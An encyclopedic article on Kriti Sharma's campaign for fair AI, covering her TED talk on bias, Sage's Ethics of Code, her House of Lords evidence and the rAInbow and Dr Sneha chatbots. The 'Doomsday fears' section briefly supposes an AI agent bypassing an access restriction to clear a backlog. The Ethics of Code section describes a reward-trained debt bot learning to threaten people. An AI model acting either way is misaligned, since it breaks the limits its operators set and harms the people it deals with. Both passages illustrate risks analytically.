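# Kriti Sharma's advocacy for ethical and socially beneficial AI

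## Sharma's career and the argument of the public talks

Kriti Sharma (born 1988) is a technologist and business executive who builds artificial intelligence (AI) products for companies and campaigns for AI that treats people fairly. She founded AI for Good UK, an organisation that applies AI to social problems, and gave a widely watched TED talk on bias. She argues that AI systems already make unfair decisions about people, that this harm deserves attention before the threat of a robot takeover, and that more varied teams and data can reduce it. Since July 2025 she has run IFS Nexus Black, which builds AI for industrial firms.

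### Career

Sharma grew up in Rajasthan, in north-west India, building her own computers and robots, as she recalls in the New Statesman's *The Policy Ask with Kriti Sharma*. She took a master's degree in advanced computer science at the University of St Andrews in 2011 and started working in banking technology the same year.

| From | Organisation | Work |
|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | Barclays | Payments products, including the Pingit app; later head of big data and advanced analytics at Barclays Africa |
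| February 2016 | Sage, an accounting software company | Mobile products and the chatbot Pegg; later vice-president of AI and ethics |
| 2018 | AI for Good UK | Founder |
| Between Sage and Thomson Reuters | GfK, a market research firm | Led a shift from selling data to selling decision software |
| October 2021 | Thomson Reuters | Chief product officer, legal technology |
| July 2023 | Rightmove, a property website | Non-executive director |
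| July 2025 | IFS Nexus Black | Chief executive |

Most of these dates are firm. LawNext's *Kriti Sharma, Chief Product Officer for Legal Tech at Thomson Reuters* (2022), a podcast page, dates Sharma's move to Thomson Reuters to October 2021, and IFS (2025) announced her Nexus Black appointment on 8 July 2025. Sources disagree about when AI for Good UK was founded. Most accounts, including the New Statesman's, give 2018, but Rightmove's *Directorate Change* (2023), a notice to investors, gives 2017. The organisation is separate from the United Nations' AI for Good summits, whose name it shares.

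Several online profiles of Sharma are out of date. Some still list her at Sage, and the booking agency Speakers Corner's page, *Kriti Sharma*, still lists her at Thomson Reuters. She has left both companies. Her entry on IFS's leadership page, *Kriti Sharma*, lists her as chief executive of Nexus Black. Rightmove still listed her on three board committees after its half-year results for 2026.

### The TEDxWarwick talk

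Sharma first gave the talk at TEDxWarwick, a locally organised TED event, under the title "Can robots create a fairer world?" TED released it in 2019 as "How to keep human bias out of AI", and it had passed two million views by early 2020.

Sharma opens *How to keep human bias out of AI* by asking how many decisions AI has made about each listener that day, week or year. She then describes friends who message her in alarm whenever robots are in the news. TED cut the messages themselves, but in *Can Robots Create a Fairer World?* she reads out one that announces "the beginning of the end" and another from a friend who was late because of watching the start of *The Terminator* in real time. She tells the audience that panic about "robot overlords" focuses on the wrong problem, and that AI carries "a more pressing danger" that people need to fix first.

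Sharma warns about algorithmic bias, which is systematic unfairness in a computer system's outputs towards some groups of people. She starts with a mild example, the adverts for pregnancy tests, fertility clinics and (in her own case) Indian marriage bureaus that women keep seeing online. She then asks what the audience would think of a person who believed that a black or Latino borrower is less likely than a white one to repay on time, that John makes a better programmer than Mary, and that a black man is more likely than a white man to reoffend. She says AI systems have recently made real decisions of this kind, but she names no lender, employer or court, so a listener cannot check the cases from the talk alone. She also lists job interviews, car insurance, credit scores and performance reviews as areas where AI now helps to judge people.

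In a shorter passage on how people talk to machines, Sharma objects to voice assistants with female voices and obedient manners. She and her colleagues at Sage had avoided this pattern by giving Pegg no gender.

Sharma is hopeful in the rest of the talk because, she says, AI is "entirely within our control". She draws three remedies from this premise. People can become aware of their own biases and those of the machines around them, make sure that diverse teams build the technology, and give it "diverse experiences to learn from".

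Her evidence on teams is mostly personal. When she posted on technical forums under her own name and photograph, strangers asked what qualified her to talk about AI. She made a new profile with a gender-neutral name and a picture of a cat wearing a jet pack, and the patronising comments stopped. She also cites an unnamed study in which code by women who hid their gender was accepted four per cent more often than men's.

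Both stories are evidence that the field treats women unfairly, but they don't bear on whether mixed teams write less biased software. Sharma moves from one claim to the other without acknowledging the shift. The claims are separate, because shutting women out of AI jobs would be wrong even if it made no difference to the product.

### How a hiring model copies past decisions

Sharma's main example is a company that uses AI to find its next technology leader. The manager has hired mostly men. The AI learns that men are more likely to be programmers, and she says it is "a very short leap" from there to treating men as better programmers and screening women out.

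A machine learning program works out the rule for a good candidate from training data, a set of past examples. Suppose 50 qualified men and 50 qualified women, all equally good, applied to a firm, and the manager hired 40 of the men and 20 of the women. A model trained to predict the manager's choices will give a qualified man a score of 0.8 and a qualified woman 0.4. Both scores accurately reflect the manager's past choices. But if the firm interviews only applicants who score above 0.5, every qualified man will get an interview and no qualified woman will, a greater disparity than the manager's two-to-one preference for men.

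Deleting the gender column helps only some of the women. Suppose 30 of the women and none of the men mention a women's sports club on the form, and the manager paid no attention to it. In the old records, the manager hired 12 of those 30 people, for a score of 0.4, and 48 of the other 70, for a score of about 0.69. The model now accepts the 20 women who mentioned no club. It still rejects the 30 who did, even though their gender is no longer in the data.

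The arithmetic also shows that Sharma's version skips a step, since hiring mostly men isn't enough by itself to produce the bias. If 90 men and 10 women apply, all equally good, and the manager hires half of each, nine-tenths of the new staff will be men, but the model will still score every applicant 0.5. The bias appears when the manager treats equal candidates unequally, or when the firm trains the model only on its current staff and looks for people who resemble them.

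Sharma's remedy is more diverse data, but if the file had 500 women instead of 50 and the manager stayed the same, a woman's score would still be 0.4. The firm needs to predict something else, such as how well people do the job. But it has performance records only for the people it hired, so the data would leave out the rejected applicants.

### Testing the remedies

Statisticians call that gap a sample selection problem. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), the closest thing to a direct test of Sharma's remedies, centres on this kind of bias. The researchers had about 400 engineers each write a program to predict a person's mathematics score from the biographical facts on a job application. Some 80% of the engineers were on a machine learning bootcamp at a large research university, where the task was graded homework. The others were freelancers with nearly four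 years' experience on average. Each engineer applied the program to 20,000 new people whose true scores the researchers already had from an international survey of adult skills, producing 8.2 million predictions in all.

The researchers split the engineers at random into four groups:

- a control group, which got training data with realistic sample selection problems;
- a group with data free of those problems;
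- a group with the flawed data and a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased;
- a group with the flawed data, the reminder and a jargon-free paper on how to correct for sample selection.

They also varied the rewards for good performance within each group. To detect discrimination directly, they gave the programs pairs of candidates identical except for gender.

Biased predictions came mostly from biased training data, which supports Sharma's third remedy. Engineers who had good data also worked more hours and responded more strongly to incentives. This effect, which the talk does not suggest, accounted for a third of the benefit of better data.

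Awareness did little to reduce bias. The reminder made the programs more accurate, but mainly by reducing the scatter in their predictions. Cowgill and colleagues also found no evidence that engineers wrote less biased code if they scored low on an implicit association test, which is meant to detect unconscious stereotypes, in this case about gender and careers. The technical paper helped engineers who understood it, but most who received it didn't follow its advice, and the group's programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

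The result on diverse teams is harder to interpret. The researchers found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased code, but they found that errors were correlated within demographic groups, especially within gender. Two men were more likely than a man and a woman to make the same mistakes, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's worked better than averaging two men's.

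The reason is statistical. If two programs have errors with the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between them, the average of the two has an error variance of σ²(1 + ρ)/2. The second programmer's work therefore halves the variance when ρ is 0 but doesn't reduce it when ρ is 1. This supports using mixed teams to improve accuracy, but averaging reduces only the errors that differ between the programs, not any slant they share.

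This study is weaker evidence against Sharma than its headline finding suggests. The engineers worked alone and the researchers combined their predictions afterwards, so the engineers could not challenge one another as members of a team could. Only about 5% of the engineers, some twenty people, were Black or Latino, which is too few to support much of a conclusion about them. The engineers were predicting real test scores, so the experiment does not address the hiring example, in which the faulty data are an unfair manager's own decisions.

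Most importantly, everyone in the experiment had the same task, chosen in advance. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether diverse teams choose better problems to work on, which is much of what Sharma wants from them. She asks for people who face different challenges and can identify "the real issues that need fixing".

*Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) draws on practitioners' accounts and lists a homogeneous team among the warning signs of bias, because a team's mix of backgrounds affects whether its members recognise and challenge their own assumptions. The practitioners stressed that they meant more than demographic diversity. *The role of team diversity in AI systems development* (2026) identifies six roles that diversity plays in recognising and reducing bias.

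These findings make Sharma's mechanism more believable but don't show how large its effect is. A developer's sense that mixed teams catch more bias is also weaker evidence than a count of the bias in what the teams produce. The current evidence suggests that better data has experimental support, that merely appealing to awareness has very little, and that diverse teams improve accuracy and may well improve fairness in a way that Cowgill and colleagues did not test.

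Sharma's own list has changed in a way that fits this. At the London School of Economics in November 2018 she put awareness first, according to Nicole Darabian, a student who wrote up the talk. *Making Artificial Intelligence Work for Everyone* (Jefferson and Sharma, 2019), a September 2019 interview for the think tank Chatham House, began instead with where the data comes from, since much of the bias starts there. Sharma still wanted varied teams, but she described them more by profession than by demographic group, naming anthropologists, ethicists, lawyers and subject experts.

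Sharma replaced awareness on the list with the question of whether an organisation acts on the system's output automatically or has a person weigh it first. This list is better than the one in the TED talk because awareness was the remedy with the weakest support, and an outsider can check which an organisation does.

### Doomsday fears

Sharma argued more sharply against doomsday talk about AI while at Thomson Reuters. She told the New Statesman that the most challenging moment of her career was "right now", because it pained her to see the rhetoric around AI skewed "towards existential risks and fear-mongering". Existential risk here is the possibility that AI destroys humanity or permanently takes away people's control over their future. She wanted people to concentrate on "the real challenges we face today".

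Sharma also supported regulation in the same interview. She called for guard rails through a globally aligned framework, praised the European Union's AI Act for its tough stance on high-risk uses, and proposed a law to help people see the sources behind an AI recommendation or know when they are dealing with a machine.

In the Chatham House interview, Sharma is milder and does not dismiss severe risks. She says only that teenagers who built AI tools stopped fearing AI because they had worked with it directly, rather than knowing it as an abstract idea from Hollywood films.

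There is a reasonable case for Sharma's ranking of bias ahead of severe risks. Bias is happening now, researchers can measure it, and some of the remedies work. Newspapers and legislatures have limited attention, so time spent on killer robots leaves less for credit scoring. But this argument about priorities doesn't settle whether severe risks are real. A person could accept every example in the TED talk and still think a catastrophe likely enough to prepare for. Ranking the two requires some estimate of how probable each harm is, how bad it would be and how much early work would help, and Sharma offers none for the severe risks. People may have picked up their fear from Hollywood, but that doesn't show whether the fear is correct.

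Sharma also treats existential risk and job losses as one worry. Near the end of the talk, she predicts yet another news story about existential risk, "robots taking over and coming for your jobs". The Irish Times' *Human biases could be biggest challenge to future of AI* reported the competing worry as job losses alone.

Elsewhere, Sharma also takes AI's effects on work seriously, so her account of its present harms extends beyond bias. She told Jefferson about the "modern-day sweatshop" side of the industry, in which people label data all day and see hate speech and other harmful material as they do it. She also described one of her own projects, which automated the dull 80% of some workers' tasks. The difficult 20% then filled their whole day, and she asked whether they should get more pay or more breaks.

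The main disagreement is over the premise that AI is entirely within human control. This is close to true for the hiring model, because the firm can inspect the scores, change the cut-off or switch the model off. People who worry about severe risks doubt that it will be true for more capable systems.

An AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, might bypass an access restriction to clear a company's backlog. This failure involves no discrimination, and it could happen even if a diverse team had built the agent and trained it on varied data. Sharma's remedies don't address this kind of failure, and she doesn't discuss it in the talk. It is more relevant to her own work now than when she gave the talk, because IFS has since appointed her to deliver "agentic AI" to industries such as energy and aerospace.

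### The United Nations role and the work with young people

In September 2018 the United Nations named Sharma to its second class of Young Leaders for the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets on poverty, inequality and other problems that member states set themselves for 2030. The role provides a platform for advocacy but no power over policy. In February 2019 UN News ran an audio item headlined "Human error far more dangerous than Artificial Intelligence". The headline ranks the two risks in the same order as her TED talk.

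Company biographies mention the title alongside a place on the Forbes "30 Under 30" list and a Points of Light award from the British prime minister. These honours are evidence that other people thought well of Sharma's work. The Future Makers Lab, a programme she helped to launch at Sage, is better evidence of what she did with young people.

Sharma described the programme to Jefferson as a collaboration between AI for Good and the Sage Foundation, Sage's charitable arm. It taught 13- to 17-year-olds from diverse backgrounds to build AI tools. The organisers had found that some young people thought they weren't clever enough for the field, which Sharma put down to a lack of role models. Others didn't know where to begin, often because their schools had no suitable curriculum. Some wanted to do something more creative and hadn't realised that AI work could be creative.

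One girl built a camera app that told her visually impaired grandmother what was going on around her. Other participants worked on climate change and on loneliness among older people. Sharma said that nine times out of ten, the tools had a positive social purpose.

The programme applies Sharma's remedy of diverse teams before participants have chosen a career. The nine-in-ten figure is her own, and she did not say how many teenagers took part. It measures what they chose to build on the course. Judging whether the programme changes who builds AI would require knowing how many of them later took up technical work, and Sharma gave no figure for that.

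## The Ethics of Code and the evidence to Parliament

Sharma's TED talk offers advice to anyone who builds or uses AI, and at Sage she tried to turn similar advice into rules for a company. On 27 June 2017 she presented the Ethics of Code, five principles for AI in business, to more than 1,000 of Sage's customers and partners in Toronto. Sage had developed the principles while building its accounting chatbot, Pegg. In a press release, *Sage shares core principles for designing AI for business* (2017), Sage urged other companies to use them.

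### The five principles

1. AI should reflect the diversity of the users it serves.
2. AI must be held to account – and so must users.
3. Reward AI for "showing its workings".
4. AI should level the playing field.
5. AI will replace, but it must also create.

Under its diversity principle, Sage asks developers to filter bias and "negative sentiment" out of the data that AI learns from. A developer serious about removing bias would find out who the users are, compare them with the people in the data, and test whether the product works worse for some groups. Filtering out negative sentiment is a separate task, and it can make bias harder to find. A customer's complaint of unfair treatment is negative sentiment, so a crude filter could delete evidence of the unfairness.

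Sage bases its accountability principle on the observation that people begin to trust an AI system after a few meaningful exchanges. It compares AI with the expert professions and argues that technology should not become "too clever to be accountable". A chatbot can't pay the fine for a tax return it gets wrong, so in practice a developer would have to name a person responsible for each kind of decision and keep records for that person to examine. The principle's heading also mentions users, but Sage sets out no duties for them.

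The heading of the "workings" principle is about explanation, but the text is mostly about training. It recommends reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, gets a numerical score for each and learns to favour those that score well. Sage wanted the score to depend on how the program behaves as well as on what it achieves. Suppose a bot chases £100 invoices, and polite reminders bring in £60 on average while threatening ones bring in £80. If the score is the number of pounds collected, the bot will learn to threaten people. If the developer deducts 30 points for each threat, threats will average 50 points and the bot will learn to be polite. If the developer deducts only 10, threats will average 70 and the bot will still learn to threaten people. Someone has to choose the penalty, and the procedure doesn't make the bot give reasons that a customer could check.

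Sharma later used this principle in its ordinary sense. In *Can AI Create a Fairer World?*, presented at a London conference for product managers, Sharma (2019) wanted people to be able to see how and why systems reach decisions in areas such as criminal justice, healthcare and finance. She also asked who is accountable when a machine makes a recommendation, which is a more useful question than how to hold the machine to account.

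The playing-field principle is about access. Sage had in mind voice technology and social robots for people with sight problems, dyslexia or limited mobility, so a developer would need to test the product with them. The last principle is that AI will take over tasks, but businesses should train people for new ones. Programmers can do little about retraining, so the duty falls on employers, who decide how to use the time that the software saves.

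Sage said that Pegg had "100% compliance" with the five principles, but it did not say how it had measured this, and it's hard to see how compliance with a principle like "level the playing field" could be measured as a percentage. Stephen Kelly, then Sage's chief executive, made a similar claim in *AI: telling the truths of a force for good*, a 2018 article for the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. He credited Sharma with developing the code and wrote that Sage made sure its AI developers strictly adhered to it. His examples were about recruiting teams as varied as their users, including writers, linguists and sociologists.

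Sage has since described a more definite procedure. According to its web page *Building AI responsibly*, it assesses every new AI product against its AI and data ethics principles before anyone writes code.

### Pegg and the gender of assistants

Pegg let small businesses track expenses and manage their finances through messaging apps such as Facebook Messenger and Slack. By June 2017, a year after its general release, it had tens of thousands of users in 135 countries. Sharma's influence on the product is clearest in its personality. Besides giving Pegg no gender, Sage did not let it pass for a person, an approach Sharma has called "embracing botness".

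Sharma told the House of Lords in November 2017 that it bothered her to see "all these servile female assistants turning lights on and off" while AI bankers and lawyers had very male personalities. In her 2019 talk, she contrasted Alexa, Siri and Cortana, which play music and place orders, with IBM's Watson and Salesforce's Einstein, which help with important business decisions.

The argument about stereotypes is separate from the one about deception, because an assistant with a woman's name and voice can be open about being a machine, while a genderless one can still mislead people into thinking that a human is typing.

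Recent research supports part of the argument about stereotypes. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2025), Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri had 402 people play the prisoner's dilemma with partners labelled as humans or AI bots, and as male, female, non-binary or gender-neutral. In this game, each player does best by betraying a partner who cooperates, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Participants tended to exploit female-labelled bots, and distrust male-labelled ones, more than they did human partners with the same labels. So a gender label alone can change how people treat a machine. But the harm to women that worries Sharma depends on people carrying the habit over from machines to colleagues, which the study didn't test.

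Leaving the gender out may not be enough either. Wong and Kim (2023) asked 1,552 people across five studies about ChatGPT, which also has no official gender. People were more likely to see it as male than female, although this could reverse when the researchers highlighted abilities such as emotional support. Users may therefore apply gender stereotypes to a bot designed to be neutral. Pegg's name also suggests a woman, as "Peg" is an old short form of Margaret.

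### The hearing of 7 November 2017

Sharma gave her evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which the House had set up that June. She appeared with James Luke of IBM and Andrew de Rozairo of SAP, a German business software company. The session covers Questions 76 to 84 in UK Parliament's transcript.

Sharma began with small firms. She said that about 55% of them still relied on pen and paper, spreadsheets and fragmented data, and that businesses spent 120 days a year on administration. Ending that waste could add £34 billion to the economy.

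In its written evidence, Sage equated the 120 days with about 5% of the manpower of an average small or medium-sized business. That implies a firm with roughly 2,400 working days a year, or ten to eleven full-time staff, whereas 5.4 million of the UK's 5.7 million such businesses had fewer than ten staff. Sage expected the £34 billion gain if businesses became 5% more productive. That 5% matches the entire share of time spent on administration, so the figure looks more like an upper limit than a forecast. Sage sold the software that was supposed to produce the gain, but Sharma told the committee that firms can automate processes without using AI.

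When the Bishop of Oxford asked about ethics, Sharma listed five principles that differed slightly from the published five. She added "AI should not pretend to be human" and left out rewarding AI for showing its workings. She also changed the playing-field principle to one about working with start-ups and sharing technology. The bishop liked the list and, citing the added principle, asked whether Sage held itself to a higher standard than the makers of Siri and Alexa. Sharma said yes, because Sage handled people's accounts, payroll and payments. She added that the standard would ideally be the same for consumer products.

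Luke wondered why anyone should single out AI, since ethics ought to apply to every new IT system. Sharma did not answer him directly, but her evidence contains a possible reply. The hiring model in her TED talk learned a rule that nobody chose, unlike an ordinary payroll program, which follows rules that somebody wrote. That difference is a reason for extra checks on systems that learn, but not on everything companies sell as AI.

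The chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, then asked whether the companies expected their customers to follow these principles. De Rozairo said that SAP could encourage and educate customers but could not mandate what they did, and confirmed that there was no contractual requirement. Sharma went further, saying that anyone developing on Sage's platform should have to meet its standards, much as Apple screens every app before listing it. A platform owner can enforce such standards by refusing access, but that sanction does not apply to customers who misuse the finished product.

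She also weakened the case for voluntary codes by admitting that ethical work in the industry depended on individuals who had volunteered because they cared, when it should be normal practice in every company. The bishop asked which body should regulate it. "I would not even call it regulation," Sharma replied. She wanted senior executives to take responsibility for ethics, because a developer who raises it only when asking for a project's funding has probably left it too late. Lord Clement-Jones suggested the term "comply or explain", and she agreed. Under that model, a company either follows a code or says publicly why it has not. The government would help companies merge their codes into one checklist for boards to consider alongside their other risks.

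Baroness Grender was impatient with this. "Guidelines feels a little passive to me," she said, and asked for specific proposals on prejudice. Sharma described three things she did when building AI:

- create diverse datasets, and work on open ones where the data does not exist;
- search actively for bias, since no message will pop up to announce it;
- design the system's personality without falling back on gender stereotypes.

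Researchers had done interesting work on detecting bias, but few had turned it into products. Sharma asked the government to fund that step, perhaps through the Challenge Fund or Innovate UK, which were funding robotics and AI but not enough of this work. She also raised an "elitism problem", saying that the field drew on people with computer science degrees, like her, and needed to reach teenagers who might never go to university.

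This was a better answer than another set of guidelines, but it left most of the checking to the companies. When Baroness Grender asked who should detect the bias, Sharma said that Sage should do so in the systems it built. As a safeguard, she wanted researchers to publish their datasets with their papers so that anyone could test the results.

Sharma said that creating diverse datasets was "not that hard". This is fair for some problems. Lord Clement-Jones brought up IBM's Watson Oncology, a cancer tool that he understood to rely on data from one American hospital. Adding data on patients from other places is the obvious way to make such a tool work there. More diverse data would help the hiring model much less.

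All three witnesses opposed a new AI regulator. Sharma's reason was that healthcare, tax and finance each needed their own rules. She thought the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European data law due to take effect the following May, covered AI "quite well" for the time being, but recommended another look soon. Her one recommendation to the committee was about education. She said schools needed the best curriculum in the world, and that it would have to change quickly because AI was starting to write its own code.

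### The committee's report and its AI code

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK* on 16 April 2018. The report cites Sharma or Sage in at least eight paragraphs, on diverse data, funding for bias detection, the use of AI to correct human prejudice, productivity, national strategy, regulators, company principles and the need to coordinate those principles. The committee therefore used her evidence, but it is harder to establish whether that evidence changed any recommendation.

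The closest link concerns funding. The committee credited Sharma with suggesting that the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund pay more attention to bias. Four paragraphs later, it recommended a specific challenge within the fund, open for applications by spring 2019, to produce tools for auditing and testing training data. The committee named no other witness in the passage about the fund. But several others had called for testing and audits, and the committee did not say whose argument had persuaded it.

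The committee gave a broader account of the causes of bias than Sharma had. She had said, "Humans are biased; machines are not, unless we train them to be". The committee quoted this as a hopeful view, but it also reported evidence from Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence that algorithms can exacerbate, hide or even create biases. It added that data can cause bias by accurately describing an unfair society.

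The committee also proposed an AI code with five principles of its own. They overlap with Sage's only in part.

| Sage, June 2017 | Nearest principle in the committee's code |
|---|---|
| Reflect users' diversity | Fairness |
| Hold AI and users to account | None |
| Reward AI for showing its workings | Intelligibility |
| Level the playing field | The common good, loosely |
| Create as well as replace | A right to education, so that citizens can flourish alongside AI |
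| None | Protection of data rights and privacy |
| None | No autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" people |

The ban on deception resembles the principle that Sharma added at the hearing, but the committee may have got the idea elsewhere. Three weeks before she appeared, Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, had told the same committee that chatbots and care robots could deceive people into believing that the machine cared about them. He called this a special property of AI that needed special ethical attention.

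Sage and the committee differed more sharply over explanation. Sage wanted developers to reward AI for showing its workings. The committee said that nobody should deploy a system with a substantial effect on a person's life unless it could fully explain its decisions, even if this meant delaying some uses of neural networks. A developer could follow Sage's principle and still release such a system without it being able to explain its decisions.

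The committee shared Baroness Grender's doubts about voluntary principles and warned of "a meaningless box-ticking exercise". It cited the chip company Nvidia, whose witness had struggled to say how the firm made sure staff followed its ethical principles. The committee suggested that an outside body could oversee the companies that signed the code and withdraw its seal of approval from those that broke it. It also suggested that the code could in time become a basis for law. Sharma had asked for a shared checklist and for boards to take responsibility, but had not proposed outside oversight.

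The committee agreed with the three companies that blanket rules for AI would be inappropriate "at this stage". So did many other witnesses, including techUK, a trade association, and the Law Society. But at least one committee member, Lord Holmes, who had asked Sharma about the problems of developing AI for business, has since called for legislation. He told the Lords on 4 June 2026 that the country needed a cross-sector AI regulation bill "now", according to Hansard (2026), the official record of debates.

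### Sage's 2018 paper and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

Sage returned to the subject of company boards in August 2018 with a position paper, *Building a Competitive, Ethical AI Economy*. Government representatives and global businesses contributed, techUK among them, according to WiredGov's *Sage report on Building a Competitive, Ethical AI Economy*. The first of the paper's four "pillars" was AI corporate governance, under which companies were to write or revise their governance frameworks to include ethical technology policies, led from the top. Sharma had told the bishop something similar nine months earlier.

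The paper grew out of a discussion that Sage hosted under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The rule helps officials and executives speak freely, but it also means a reader can't tell which proposals came from government and which came from the companies that would have to follow them.

In November 2018 the government appointed Sharma and the Bishop of Oxford to the first board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Matt Hancock, the minister responsible when the government planned the Centre, had told the Lords committee that it would develop an ethical framework, recommend policy changes, promote standards for using data and speak up for the technology's benefits, but would not be a regulator. Promoting the benefits fits poorly with the other tasks, because a body that advertises AI has a reason to be lenient about its faults.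 The committee had also wanted the Centre to draw up the AI code, and thought it might oversee the companies that signed it.

The Centre's early publications included short papers in 2019 on deepfakes, personal insurance and smart speakers. Its review of bias in algorithmic decision-making, published in November 2020, came closest to Sharma's subject. It examined recruitment, financial services, policing and local government, and recommended legally requiring public bodies to be open about algorithms that significantly influence important decisions about people. This was a firmer measure than the board-level governance Sharma had favoured in 2017. The Centre published as an institution, so the review doesn't show what any one board member argued for.

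The government had intended to give the Centre a basis in law but never did. It disbanded the Centre's advisory board in September 2023. In February 2024 it renamed the Centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a team inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

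## The chatbots for domestic violence and sexual health

In November 2018, the month Sharma joined the Centre's board, AI for Good UK launched rAInbow, a chatbot for people facing domestic violence in South Africa. In April 2019 the organisation helped an Indian non-profit launch Dr Sneha, a chatbot that answers young people's questions about sex and contraception. Both chatbots applied Sharma's ideas in situations where a software failure could harm users.

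### How rAInbow worked

The Soul City Institute for Social Justice, a South African campaigning organisation, interviewed victims about how they look for help and ran focus groups on whether they would trust help that came through a phone, IOL (2018) reported at the launch. Victims wanted advice without revealing who they were. Lebogang Ramafoko, Soul City's chief executive, said they wanted "to engage without committing". People who knew a victim wanted to give advice but weren't sure their advice was right. Soul City used this research to shape the bot's answers, and the Sage Foundation paid for the project. In her TED talk, Sharma calls for people who can identify the real problems, and in this project survivors identified them.

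A woman who wanted to use rAInbow searched for "Hi rAInbow" in Facebook Messenger, without downloading an app or giving any personal details. She could then type a question such as "I feel threatened in my relationship. Can you help?", one of the samples from the launch. According to *Chatbot counsels gender-based violence victims* (Malinga, 2018), the bot used natural language processing, meaning that software worked out the topic from her own wording. She could read about the signs of abuse and her legal rights in simple language, or follow a story about a character in a similar relationship, which might help her recognise abuse she had taken for normal. In 2021, when rAInbow was a finalist in its awards, the World Justice Project wrote that the bot directed users to an outside service that suited their problem. The makers described this as signposting, not a transfer to a counsellor, so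 she had to contact the service herself.

The TED talk describes a more ambitious AI service that could raise the alarm for a woman who can't safely speak aloud. The makers' accounts of rAInbow mention legal information but no alarm.

Sharma promised at the launch that rAInbow would never judge victims, tell them what to do or put them at risk. Her team could keep the first two promises by writing the replies carefully, but victims' safety also depended on who else could read their phones.

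The service was free, but using it required mobile data. In the launch speech, *What would happen if one woman…*, Soul City's head of advocacy, Makutoane (2018), warned that South African data prices were among the highest in the world and that poor women had much less access to the internet.

### What the usage figures count

All the main usage figures come from rAInbow's makers. These figures appear in Sharma's TED profile, a 2019 article that she and Joanne van der Walt of the Sage Foundation wrote for IOL, a first-anniversary post by the Soul City Institute, and the World Justice Project entry.

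| Period | Source | Conversations | Users | Conversations per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three months | IOL | 150,000 | Not given | |
| First 100 days | Sharma's TED profile | Nearly 200,000 | Not given | |
| Launch to an unstated date in 2019 | IOL | Over 200,000 | 7,000 | About 29 |
| First year | Soul City Institute | Over 800,000 | More than 16,000 | About 50 |
| First two years | World Justice Project | Over 1,000,000 | 20,000 | About 50 |

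The two earliest figures are hard to reconcile. Three months is about 92 days, so for both to be right, rAInbow would have had to hold nearly 50,000 conversations in the next eight days, at three or four times its earlier daily rate. At least one of the figures is probably a rough estimate.

A bigger problem is that the last column implies the average user had 50 separate conversations with a chatbot about abuse, which is hard to believe. None of these sources defines a "conversation", and the word may mean something closer to a single exchange. Dr Sneha's researchers counted messages and sessions separately, and found that the average user exchanged 56.2 messages over 1.9 sessions, or about 30 messages a session. If rAInbow's makers were counting messages, and its sessions were about as long, 800,000 "conversations" would amount to roughly 27,000 sessions.

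The number of users is therefore the better measure of rAInbow's reach. More than 16,000 people used it in a year, which is respectable for a small project, although the figure may include worried friends and people who clicked on a paid advert and left.

Conversations with rAInbow could provide detail on how and when victims ask for help. Victims were more likely to write something like "something doesn't feel right" than to use the word "violence", which only one in 1,000 did. A helpline that advertises itself with that word may therefore miss many of the people it is for. Soul City said that rAInbow had provided solid data on domestic violence in South Africa "for the first time". That claim is too strong, since Malinga's launch report already quoted estimates of how many South African women had experienced partner violence, and people who choose to message a bot are not a representative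 sample.

Use was also three times higher after hours. If that compares total use outside nine-to-five with total use within it, the hourly rate was about one and a half times as high, because the period outside office hours is twice as long. That is still a good reason to run the service around the clock.

### Privacy on a shared phone

Sharma and van der Walt reported that around 30% of rAInbow's users thought it acceptable for a partner to check their phone. They presented this as a finding about digital abuse, but it also affects how safe the bot is to use, because Messenger keeps a record of the chat. A partner who opened the app could find a woman's questions about leaving him.

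In *An Artificial Intelligence Chatbot for Young People's Sexual and Reproductive Health* (2022), Wang, Gupta and colleagues pointed out the same danger for users of Dr Sneha, a chatbot that also ran on Messenger. They imagined a controlling husband discovering that his wife had been learning about injectable contraception. Makutoane hoped that rAInbow's neutral name would help protect users. A partner glancing at a list of chats might not notice it, but anyone who opened the thread would see what it was about.

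Later designers have taken more precautions. AinoAid, a chatbot that a European research project built for survivors, runs on an ordinary website and always shows a button that switches the screen to Google. Vogt, Giljohann and colleagues (2025) explain in *From needs assessment to usability testing* that the site also advises people to browse in private mode and clear their history. A frightened person may forget to do either, and the exit button doesn't delete anything.

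The privacy promises for rAInbow were mainly about what its makers would do with the data. On launch day, Stuff, a South African technology site, reported that the makers would collect no identifying information and would use the conversations only to draw attention to domestic violence. A year later, Soul City said that they used anonymised conversations to improve the bot and to help organisations decide where to focus. By 2021, the World Justice Project entry listed training the language software on users' data. These uses are sensible, but they go beyond what Stuff had described. Removing names may not be enough to keep users anonymous, because a description of an injury, a workplace and two children can identify someone.

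### Dr Sneha

The Population Foundation of India developed the chatbot Dr Sneha with AI for Good UK. The character came from the foundation's television drama *Main Kuch Bhi Kar Sakti Hoon* ("I, A Woman, Can Achieve Anything"), in which a doctor gives up a lucrative practice in Mumbai and returns to her village. The first version of the bot, which the researchers call SnehAI, offered menus and fixed replies. About 84 adolescents and 19 adults helped shape it.

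From April 2020 users could also type questions in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The software first checked each message against stored word patterns and sent the matching reply if it found one. Otherwise, a Microsoft language service picked out key words, predicted what the person wanted and chose a reply on that basis, so a wrong prediction led to a wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues studied the bot's use from May to September 2020. The seven researchers included staff of the foundation and of AI for Good UK, whose data team also analysed a sample of 15,000 messages. The evaluation was therefore not independent, but it is far more informative than anything the makers of rAInbow published. The bot and 135,263 people exchanged 8.2 million messages. The bot sent 62% of these, including some that a technical fault in July made it repeat. The researchers sorted nearly 100,000 typed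 questions by topic and found that 57% were about safe sex, a category that included consent and unplanned pregnancy.

People opened the section on helplines 71,211 times, about 5% of all visits to the bot's content. This is the study's closest measure of referrals. The bot couldn't place a call, and the researchers collected no data directly from users, so they couldn't tell how many people rang a helpline or what happened when they did.

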